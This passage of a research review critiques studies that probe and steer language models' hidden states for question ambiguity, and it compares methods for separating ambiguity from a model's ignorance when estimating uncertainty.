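The evidence for Gemma 7B is weaker. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found massive activations in this model only when the input included a start token, and it does not establish whether the key coordinate, 1995, is among those affected. Gemma 7B also has an unusual spike in the last layer, so results from the other two models may not carry over.

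*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations in the closely related Llama-3-8B peak at only 30 to 40, which seems to conflict with the values for Llama. However, massive activations affect so few tokens that a measurement could miss them entirely if it left out the first token.

### Whether length could explain the accuracy

Even if the key coordinates mainly measure length, length might not separate the two classes well enough. If question lengths in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, a threshold on length is 90% accurate only when the two averages differ by about 2.6 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens, clarifying a question would have to add more than six tokens on average. The two clarifications quoted above add only two words each, so either most edits are longer or the coordinates also reflect something else. Other differences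 in wording could contribute through the ordinary values on the remaining tokens.

The transfer results do not establish whether the probes detect ambiguity, because both datasets clarify questions by adding words. A probe that had learned to classify long questions as clear would also transfer from one dataset to the other.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their key-coordinate probes on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, most of which are unambiguous. The probes classified between 89% and 98.5% of the questions as clear. This shows that they rarely mistake clear trivia questions for ambiguous ones, but a probe that labelled every question clear would score 100%. Trivia questions also tend to be long because they include several clues, so a probe that detected only length might classify them correctly too.

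Three simple tests would help decide between the explanations. Researchers could train a classifier on the number of tokens alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's. They could also leave the first token out of the average. The best test would be to compare questions of matched length, such as "Who was the president in 1989 in that country?" and "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" The probe should still separate these questions if it detects ambiguity, but not if it detects length.

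The probe results show that averaged hidden states distinguish original questions from their clarified versions, but until someone reports such a test, the results do not show that the models represent ambiguity. The models may still represent it, since other coordinates could carry information about ambiguity even if one carries a length signal.

### Steering towards abstention

Zhang and colleagues' intervention experiment may address the concern that a coordinate only measures length, because changing such a coordinate would not be expected to affect how a model handles ambiguous questions. They took hidden states from clear questions and from ambiguous questions on which a model had asked for clarification or declined to answer, and found the direction along which the combined states varied most. They then steered the model with this direction, either in full or only at selected coordinates,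 on 500 ambiguous questions that it had answered directly. GPT-4.1 judged whether the model now abstained.

| Model | Dataset | Key coordinates only | 100 coordinates | All coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AmbigQA | 18.0% | 38.4% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | SituatedQA | 23.8% | 35.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AmbigQA | 52.0% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SituatedQA | 50.4% | 74.0% | 93.2% |
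| Gemma 7B | AmbigQA | 13.2% | 28.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 7B | SituatedQA | 11.6% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

In Llama, steering three coordinates produced 83% of the full effect on AmbigQA and 54% on SituatedQA. Steering a single coordinate in Mistral and in Gemma produced between 20% and 32%. Steering in the reverse direction led Llama to directly answer more than half of the ambiguous questions on which it had abstained, and led Mistral and Gemma to answer between 17% and 23% of theirs.

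These coordinates clearly can affect the models' answers, but massive activations are important to nearly everything a model does. Owen and colleagues set them to zero in Mistral-7B-v0.3, the base version of the model that Zhang and colleagues used. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5 to about 26 million. Replacing the massive values with their averages left perplexity unchanged. Disturbing such a coordinate could therefore change answers for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

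Part of the reason is that a model rescales each token's vector before the attention and MLP steps. It divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller. Adding a large value at coordinate 2070 would therefore weaken whatever the other coordinates represent. Zhang and colleagues did not steer randomly chosen coordinates by the same amount, so their results do not show how much of the effect is specific to the coordinates they selected.

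The steering direction also mixes ambiguity with abstention, because one group of questions was ambiguous and led the model to abstain, while the other was clear and did not. Each input also had a suffix to encourage the intended style of response, which may have influenced the direction. AmbiSteer, another steering method, has a related limitation because it decodes whether a model's answer takes ambiguity into account rather than whether the question is ambiguous.

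The measure of success is just as broad. After steering, Mistral replied to a question about who had won the most men's world cups that the answer depended on the context, which is a reasonable response to ambiguity. But Gemma replied to a question about Iraq's current prime minister that it had no access to real-time information. GPT-4.1 was explicitly instructed to count such statements about missing knowledge as successful abstentions. Counting requests for clarification separately would better show whether steering makes a model respond to ambiguity or merely makes it more reluctant to answer.

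### Directions from pairs of sentences

Nikas and colleagues placed each AmbiEnt sentence in a prompt that defined ambiguity, gave eight labelled examples and asked for a Yes or No answer. They recorded the hidden state just after the final "Answer:" instead of averaging over tokens. They then applied difference-in-means to matched pairs, subtracting the clear version's state from the ambiguous version's and averaging the differences separately for each type of ambiguity.

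The A/T effect cannot arise here because they read one token at a fixed position in the prompt. Length could still matter in other ways, since most of their clarified examples are longer than the originals. A more serious problem is that they take the hidden state just before the model answers Yes or No. The direction may therefore represent that upcoming answer, as Lu's endorsement direction represented a model's assessment of an answer.

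To test the directions, Nikas and colleagues steered seven models with between roughly 4 and 70 billion parameters. They measured a model's verdict on a sentence s as

ψ(s) = log P(Yes) − log P(No),

and the effect of steering as

Δ(s) = ψ(s) steered towards "ambiguous" − ψ(s) steered towards "clear".

The selectivity of a direction is the average Δ for ambiguous sentences minus the average Δ for their clear versions. Suppose steering an ambiguous sentence both ways along the direction gives ψ values of 1.5 and 0.3, and steering its clear version gives −0.6 and −1.2. Then Δ is 1.2 for the ambiguous sentence and 0.6 for the clear version, so the selectivity is 0.6.

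Selectivity helps rule out that a direction simply makes the model more likely to say Yes. Such a direction would affect both sentences about equally, so its selectivity would be close to zero. Nikas and colleagues found the highest selectivity in the lower-middle layers of most models, and they describe the steering effect as selective but weak.

A real ambiguity direction could have a selectivity of zero. Suppose a model represents ambiguity by a number a, which is 1 for ambiguous sentences and −1 for clear ones, and computes its verdict as ψ = 2a. Raising a from 0.5 below its original value to 0.5 above it increases ψ by 2 for every sentence, so the selectivity is zero even though the model computes its verdict from a. High selectivity shows that a direction's effect depends on the sentence, but not how well the direction represents ambiguity. A more direct test would be to use the directions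 to classify new sentences as ambiguous or clear, including sentences with a different type of ambiguity.

The example outputs show that steering a model towards ambiguity can make it describe a second reading that the question does not have. Asked for the current Dalai Lama's year of birth, one unsteered model correctly answered 1935 and wrote that there was no ambiguity. After steering, it wrote that the question was slightly ambiguous and described a fictional fifteenth Dalai Lama born in 1965. It still chose 1935, but its confidence fell from 5 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

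### Using ambiguity directions to improve calibration

Nikas and colleagues mainly aimed to make models' confidence more accurate. A model that ignores alternative readings may be too confident in its answer, and making better use of information about ambiguity might correct this. Steering alone improved calibration only sporadically. For confidence based on answer probabilities in Llama-3.3-70B, the type of ambiguity that worked best differed across the three benchmarks. The best settings all used the strongest steering tested, which added a vector twice as long as the average hidden state. Ambiguity directions beat most of 20 random directions only in some settings.

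They therefore developed a fine-tuning method called DART, for Direction-Aligned Regularization for Tuning. It builds on LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. DART adds a penalty for changing the hidden states in directions unrelated to ambiguity. For each training question, it minimises

(1 − λ) × (error on the answer) + λ × ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖².

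Here h₀ is the original hidden state at the chosen layer, h is the state after the change, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the span of the four ambiguity directions. The double bars denote length. For example, if a training step moves a hidden state by (3, 4) and the ambiguity directions span only the first coordinate, the penalty is 4² = 16, and the movement of 3 adds nothing to it.

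The weight λ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. When λ is 0.9, the penalty has nine times the weight of the answer error, and when λ is 0.1, the proportions are reversed. DART therefore puts little pressure on the model to become even more certain of answers it already gets right.

The results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA include a control with random directions in place of the ambiguity directions. The calibration error is a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), and F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer.

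| Method | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

DART with ambiguity directions reduced the calibration error by 0.453. Ordinary LoRA achieved 92% of that reduction (0.416), and DART with random directions achieved 90%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from fine-tuning on question answering, not from anything specific to ambiguity. The choice of directions might explain the difference of 0.046 between the two versions of DART. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, DART with ambiguity directions also did better than the average of 20 sets of random directions.

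Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat. A random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly everything the model represents, so fine-tuning gains little from being allowed to make changes along it. Any meaningful set of directions might do better than random ones. Nikas and colleagues compared ambiguity with sentiment, but only in the steering experiments. Fine-tuning with directions for sentiment, difficulty or the answer "Yes" would show whether the benefit is specific to ambiguity.

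The benchmarks also make ambiguity a less obvious explanation. Most MMLU questions are exam questions with one intended reading, so overlooked readings are unlikely to be the main cause of overconfidence there. AmbigQA contains both ambiguous and clear questions. If DART helps a model account for ambiguity, the model's confidence should fall more on the ambiguous ones, so separate results for each type would be informative.

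Simpler methods may be enough if the only goal is better calibration. Rescaling the confidence scores after the model has answered also reduced calibration error substantially, without using information about ambiguity or changing the answers. Combining rescaling with LoRA or DART often reduced it further. Nikas and colleagues caution that DART's success does not necessarily mean they have found representations of ambiguity, and they did not compare ambiguity with uncertainty or difficulty.

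### Several readings at once, and vague statements

Detecting that a sentence is ambiguous is different from representing its readings. A model could learn that "bank" is often ambiguous and still process "We reached the bank" as a sentence about a river. It could also keep both meanings available without any general signal for ambiguity. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Nikas and colleagues test which readings a model represents, because their labels record only whether a text is ambiguous. Averaging over tokens also discards information about where in the question the ambiguity arises, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a token-level analysis as future work.

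Generated text can give some indication of whether a model represents both meanings of an ambiguous sentence. Nikas and colleagues asked a model what "Maria spilled the beans" means. Without steering, it explained both the literal and the figurative meaning. When steered towards "clear", it gave only the figurative one. But a model can write about two meanings in turn without representing both while it reads the sentence.

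A direct test would be to train one probe on sentences clearly about river banks and another on sentences clearly about financial banks, then apply both to the end of "We reached the bank". High scores on both would suggest that the model keeps both readings available. Researchers would have to compare the scores sentence by sentence, because a model that represented only the river reading in half the sentences and only the financial reading in the rest would have the same average scores as one that gave both readings equal weight in every sentence.

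Vague statements also need their own test. Nikas and colleagues explicitly exclude vagueness, and Zhang and colleagues' questions mostly lack a time, a place or some other detail that a user could supply. "Stoop is tall" has a single meaning even if Stoop is a borderline case, and people who agree on what "Chess is boring" means can disagree about whether it is true. A probe trained only on ambiguous and clarified text has not been trained to distinguish such statements from either class, so it could label them ambiguous or clear. Varying Stoop's stated height from 150 to 200 centimetres would test this. The sentence has the same number of readings at every height, so if the ambiguity score peaked at the borderline heights, the probe would be responding to vagueness too.

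## Telling ambiguity apart from uncertainty

A probe for ambiguity might respond to ignorance as well as to vagueness, because a model's answers can vary when a question has several readings and also when the model does not know the answer. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each:

| Question | Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most common type of rock in Earth's crust? | Granite 5, mafic rock 5 | 1 bit |
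| What is the largest lake in Sweden? | Vänern 5, Vättern 5 | 1 bit |

The rock question comes from AmbigQA. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) explain in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that mafic rock (the dark kind that includes basalt) dominates the oceanic crust, while granite is the most common rock in the continental crust, so each answer is correct on one reading. The lake question has one reading and one answer, Vänern, so the model is guessing. Semantic entropy depends only on each answer's share, so it is the same for both questions. The entropy of the model's own answer probabilities would also be the same for both if each answer had a probability of 0.5.

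A model's answers can also vary because a question has more than one correct answer. "Name one princess in *Frozen*" has only one reading, but both Elsa and Anna are correct. If a model gives N valid answers equally often, the entropy of its answers is log₂ N bits, however well it knows the subject.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared these causes using 539 sets of three related questions. Each set contains a clear question with one answer, a question that accepts any of several answers, and an ambiguous question made by removing a detail from the clear one. They tested 16 uncertainty scores, all based on outputs, on five models. They measured each score's prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain answers first. The PRR is 0 for discarding at random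 and 1 for discarding the wrong answers first.

Semantic entropy had an average PRR of 0.589 on clear questions. This fell to 0.429 on questions with several valid answers and to 0.444 on a mix of clear and ambiguous questions. The first drop occurred because having several valid answers raised the uncertainty scores of correct answers. The second occurred because the models almost never asked for clarification on ambiguous questions and often settled on one reading, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions.

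A model may also not know enough to recognize that a question has a second answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question has from the number a model can produce, and reports that more capable models tend to produce more correct answers. A better-informed model could therefore look less certain about an ambiguous question.

### Comparing answers across clarifications

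Since the answers to a single prompt do not reveal why they vary, Hou and colleagues change the prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question.
2. The model under study answers each clarified question ten times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning.
3. The mutual information between answer and clarification, which is the pooled entropy minus the average entropy within each clarification, serves as the ambiguity score.

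If the model answers "mafic rock" whenever the question specifies the oceanic crust and "granite" whenever it specifies the continental crust, the pooled entropy is 1 bit and the entropy within each clarification is 0, so the ambiguity score is 1 bit. For the lake question, the model would still give each answer half the time if the question added that Sweden means the country in Scandinavia, so the entropy within clarifications would be 1 bit and the ambiguity score would be 0.

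Hou and colleagues used the score to detect which of 200 AmbigQA questions were ambiguous, with GPT-3.5 giving the answers. They also built AmbigInst, a set of tasks whose instructions are more obviously ambiguous. The table shows AUROCs for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model how ambiguous the input is | 0.550 | 0.579 |
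| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The method clearly beats semantic entropy, and the last row suggests that finding the right clarifications is the hardest step. But that row may overstate the method's performance, because AmbigQA's annotators wrote clarifications for questions they had already judged ambiguous.

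Ignorance can still raise the ambiguity score. Suppose the clarifications of the lake question are only paraphrases, and the model always guesses Vänern for "the largest lake in Sweden" and Vättern for "Sweden's biggest lake". The entropy within each version is 0, so the method attributes the full bit to ambiguity, just as it does for the rock question. This might partly explain why clear AmbigQA questions had an average ambiguity score of 0.28 instead of 0. The average for ambiguous questions was 0.67.

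*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) estimates "input ambiguity" from how answers vary across paraphrases of a question. One of its example questions, about which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on 10 December 1993, scores 0.72. The question seems to have only one reading, so the score probably reflects the model's sensitivity to wording.

### Agreement among sampled answers

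Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. They prompted the language model PaLM to write an interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering it. If d is an interpretation of question q, the probability of an answer a is

P(a|q) = Σ P(d|q) P(a|d),

summed over all interpretations. To estimate confidence, they took the model's preferred answer and counted how many of ten sampled answers matched it.

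On clear questions, this agreement score predicted correctness about as well as the probability of the generated text did (AUROC 0.830 versus 0.843). On AmbigQA, where an answer counted as correct if it was right on any listed reading, agreement reached 0.821 but text probability only 0.731. Cole and colleagues note that longer interpretations distort the probability of the text, which may explain part of this gap.

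Agreement is thus a more robust measure of confidence, but it does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The sum in the formula combines them, and the rock question and the lake question would both get an agreement of 0.5. Cole and colleagues' best method for predicting whether a question was ambiguous was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for labelling every question ambiguous.

Each of their samples includes an interpretation as well as an answer, so researchers could measure agreement separately among samples with the same interpretation. This would resemble the comparison within and between clarifications, but they would need more than ten samples to have enough for each interpretation.

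### Suggesting an answer to the model

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024 to detect ignorance even when a question has several valid answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, describe the underlying idea, which is that a model that knows the answer is less likely to change it when the prompt suggests a wrong one. The method samples an answer a, adds a sentence saying that a is a possible answer, and asks the question again to get an answer b. It then measures how strongly b depends on a:

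Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))].

Suppose the model that is guessing about the lake repeats the suggested answer 90% of the time. The four possible pairs of answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and the score is

0.9 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

A model that has learned both answers to the rock question might keep giving each one half the time, whatever the prompt suggests. All four pairs would then have a probability of 0.25 and the score would be 0. But the suggestion "granite" is a sensible clue that the user means the continental crust. A model that used this clue and repeated "granite" 90% of the time would also score 0.53, so the method could misclassify good use of context as ignorance.

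Tomov and colleagues also object that iterative prompting relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading context. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B, its PRR on AmbigQA was only 0.014, compared with 0.421 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, where most questions are clear, its PRR was 0.204, compared with 0.641 for semantic entropy.

### Predicting whether a larger model would be confident

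Another way to identify ignorance is to check whether a more knowledgeable model is also uncertain. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) applies this idea to single tokens. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may be uncertain about the next word, but a sufficiently knowledgeable one should not be. After "Vänern is", even the best model has to spread its probability over many natural continuations.

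They ran LLaMA 7B and a larger LLaMA model on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. Among tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, they kept only those for which the large model's entropy was either below 0.2 or nearly the same as the small model's. They balanced these two groups so that each preceding token was equally common in both.

A linear probe on the small model's hidden states separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.94 when the large model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. The best threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54. Because the small model was about equally uncertain in both groups, the probe must have detected something other than the amount of uncertainty. The probe for the 30-billion-parameter model also transferred from Wikipedia to programming code (0.82), European Parliament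 proceedings (0.79) and question-and-answer forums (0.88). When the researchers included tokens between the two groups, accuracy for the largest model dropped from 85% to about 75%.

If the large model is confident, and has not simply memorised the passage, then the preceding text and general knowledge are probably enough to predict the next token. More training could therefore have removed the small model's uncertainty. If the large model is uncertain, that is weaker evidence that the token is unpredictable, because both models may lack the same fact. Ahdritz and colleagues call the high-entropy group a "catch-all" for this reason. The probe might detect places where a text is about to state a name or a date, rather than a representation in the small model that it lacks the information. Balancing the preceding token does not rule this out, since a longer phrase such as "is the largest lake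 in" also signals that a place name will follow.

A phrase can have many possible continuations without having several readings. The writer of "Vänern is" can choose "a" or "located" as the next word, but nothing in the phrase needs clarifying. An ambiguous question can also have a predictable next token, for example if every plausible answer begins with "The". Even when the answers begin with different tokens, this scheme doesn't always put ambiguous questions in the same group. If the large model puts most of its probability on granite, the rock question counts as something more knowledge could resolve, but if it divides its probability between granite and mafic rock, the question falls into the catch-all group.

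The researchers also tested a method similar to iterative prompting, in which they put one of the small model's candidate tokens into an earlier copy of the prompt and measured how much this reduced the entropy of the small model's next prediction. They expected a model to copy the token more readily when it lacked knowledge. This method separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but was close to chance for smaller Pythia models.

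*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) adapts the probe to predict the divergence between a model's predictions and those of a reference. Because the probe outputs a number rather than one of two classes, it can represent uncertainty that more knowledge would only partly remove.

### Questions with several valid answers

Tomov and colleagues compare models with estimated answer distributions instead of with a larger model. If p is the model's distribution over answers and p* is the true one, their measure of total uncertainty splits into

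cross-entropy = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

H(p*) is the variety among correct answers. The divergence KL(p*‖p), which they take as epistemic uncertainty, is zero when the two distributions match.

To estimate p*, Tomov and colleagues counted the Wikipedia passages that linked the subject of a question to each valid answer. For a question that asks for one princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. Tomov and colleagues call these questions ambiguous, but they reworded them to ask for any one of several correct answers, so their experiments mostly concern questions with several valid answers rather than questions that can be read in several ways.

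They prove that no score calculated from the model's answer distribution p alone can reliably tell epistemic uncertainty from valid variety. Suppose p gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If the true distribution p* does the same, the divergence between them is 0. If only one answer is correct, the divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, but any score based on p alone stays the same. The proof covers semantic entropy, but not methods that compare clarifications, which use several distributions, or methods that read hidden states, which may contain information missing from p.

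The researchers therefore also trained probes to predict the divergence from the hidden state at the last token of the input. They tested three models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table shows concordance, the chance that a score correctly ranks two questions by their divergence. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
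| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Every method did much worse when questions had several valid answers. Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states also contain no information about epistemic uncertainty beyond what is in the answer distribution. Their evidence for this is weaker than their proof about output scores. On MAQA*, the linear probe beat semantic entropy in all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07, even though each probe was trained on only about 312 questions. More data might improve the probes, although the linear ones did no better on AmbigQA*, which provided about 1,700 training questions.

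The quantity the probes had to predict is also debatable. A model that always names Elsa is never wrong, but its answers do not match the Wikipedia frequencies. The researchers assign missing answers a probability of 0.01, which makes this model's divergence about 1.3 bits, and in one analysis they count anything above 1 bit as uncertain. They found that instruction-tuned models often give the same answer every time, so this is not rare. A probe could therefore fail to predict the divergence and still detect whether the model knows a correct answer.

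*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses the same two datasets to test a model designed to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. This is closer to Tomov and colleagues' recommendation to model uncertainty during training instead of trying to extract it afterwards.

### Probes for ambiguity and for ignorance

Staliūnaitė and colleagues provide better evidence that hidden states contain information about ambiguity itself. They trained a logistic regression probe to predict AmbigQA's ambiguity labels from the hidden state at the last token of Llama-3.1-8B's answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.73 for a middle layer and 0.71 for the final one, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. The probe therefore did more than reproduce semantic entropy.

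They also kept the questions' original wording, because they suspect that Zhang and colleagues' probes detected surface differences between original and clarified questions. The length added by clarification therefore cannot explain the new result, but the probe may still rely on topic or phrasing. On TriviaQA, where a language model supplied the ambiguity labels, the middle-layer probe reached only 0.56, no better than the output scores.

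The researchers then used a classifier's predicted ambiguity to improve error detection. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy for Qwen3-14B had a PRR of 0.641. Adding the true ambiguity labels raised it to 0.673, while adding the predictions raised it to 0.759. The researchers suggest that the predictions helped more because a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the classifier's inputs included uncertainty scores, so its predictions probably also carried information about ignorance. That would also explain the results for iterative prompting, where the true labels did not improve the PRR of 0.204 but the predictions raised it to 0.568.

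*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) trains a probe on 240 medical questions, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. The probe reads the hidden state before the model starts to answer. The paper presents this as a way to separate ambiguity from answer generation. But the probe might still detect ignorance as well as ambiguity, because Kossen and colleagues predicted semantic entropy from hidden states at the same stage.

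*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tries to measure both sources, with one score for the input and another for the model's response. To score the response, it takes the hidden states from several late layers at each token, combines them with random weights, and measures the uncertainty of the resulting predictions. The paper shows mathematically that this estimate becomes more stable with more random combinations, but not that it responds only to ignorance. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes an "uncertain direction" in hidden states. In one example, a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, but its hidden state is close to this direction. Hidden states may therefore reveal uncertainty that does not appear in sampled answers, but the direction would not by itself identify the source.

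No one seems to have published a direct test of whether an ambiguity probe gives high scores to clear questions that the model cannot answer. Such a test would need both clear and ambiguous questions about facts the model can recall, and both kinds about facts it cannot. The probe should separate clear from ambiguous questions in both cases, and its scores for clear questions should not depend on whether the model can answer them.

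Goloburda and colleagues built question sets that would suit this test well, although they did not examine hidden states. Each ambiguous question has a clear version with a single answer, so researchers could use that version to check whether the model knows the relevant fact. They would still have to match the questions for length.
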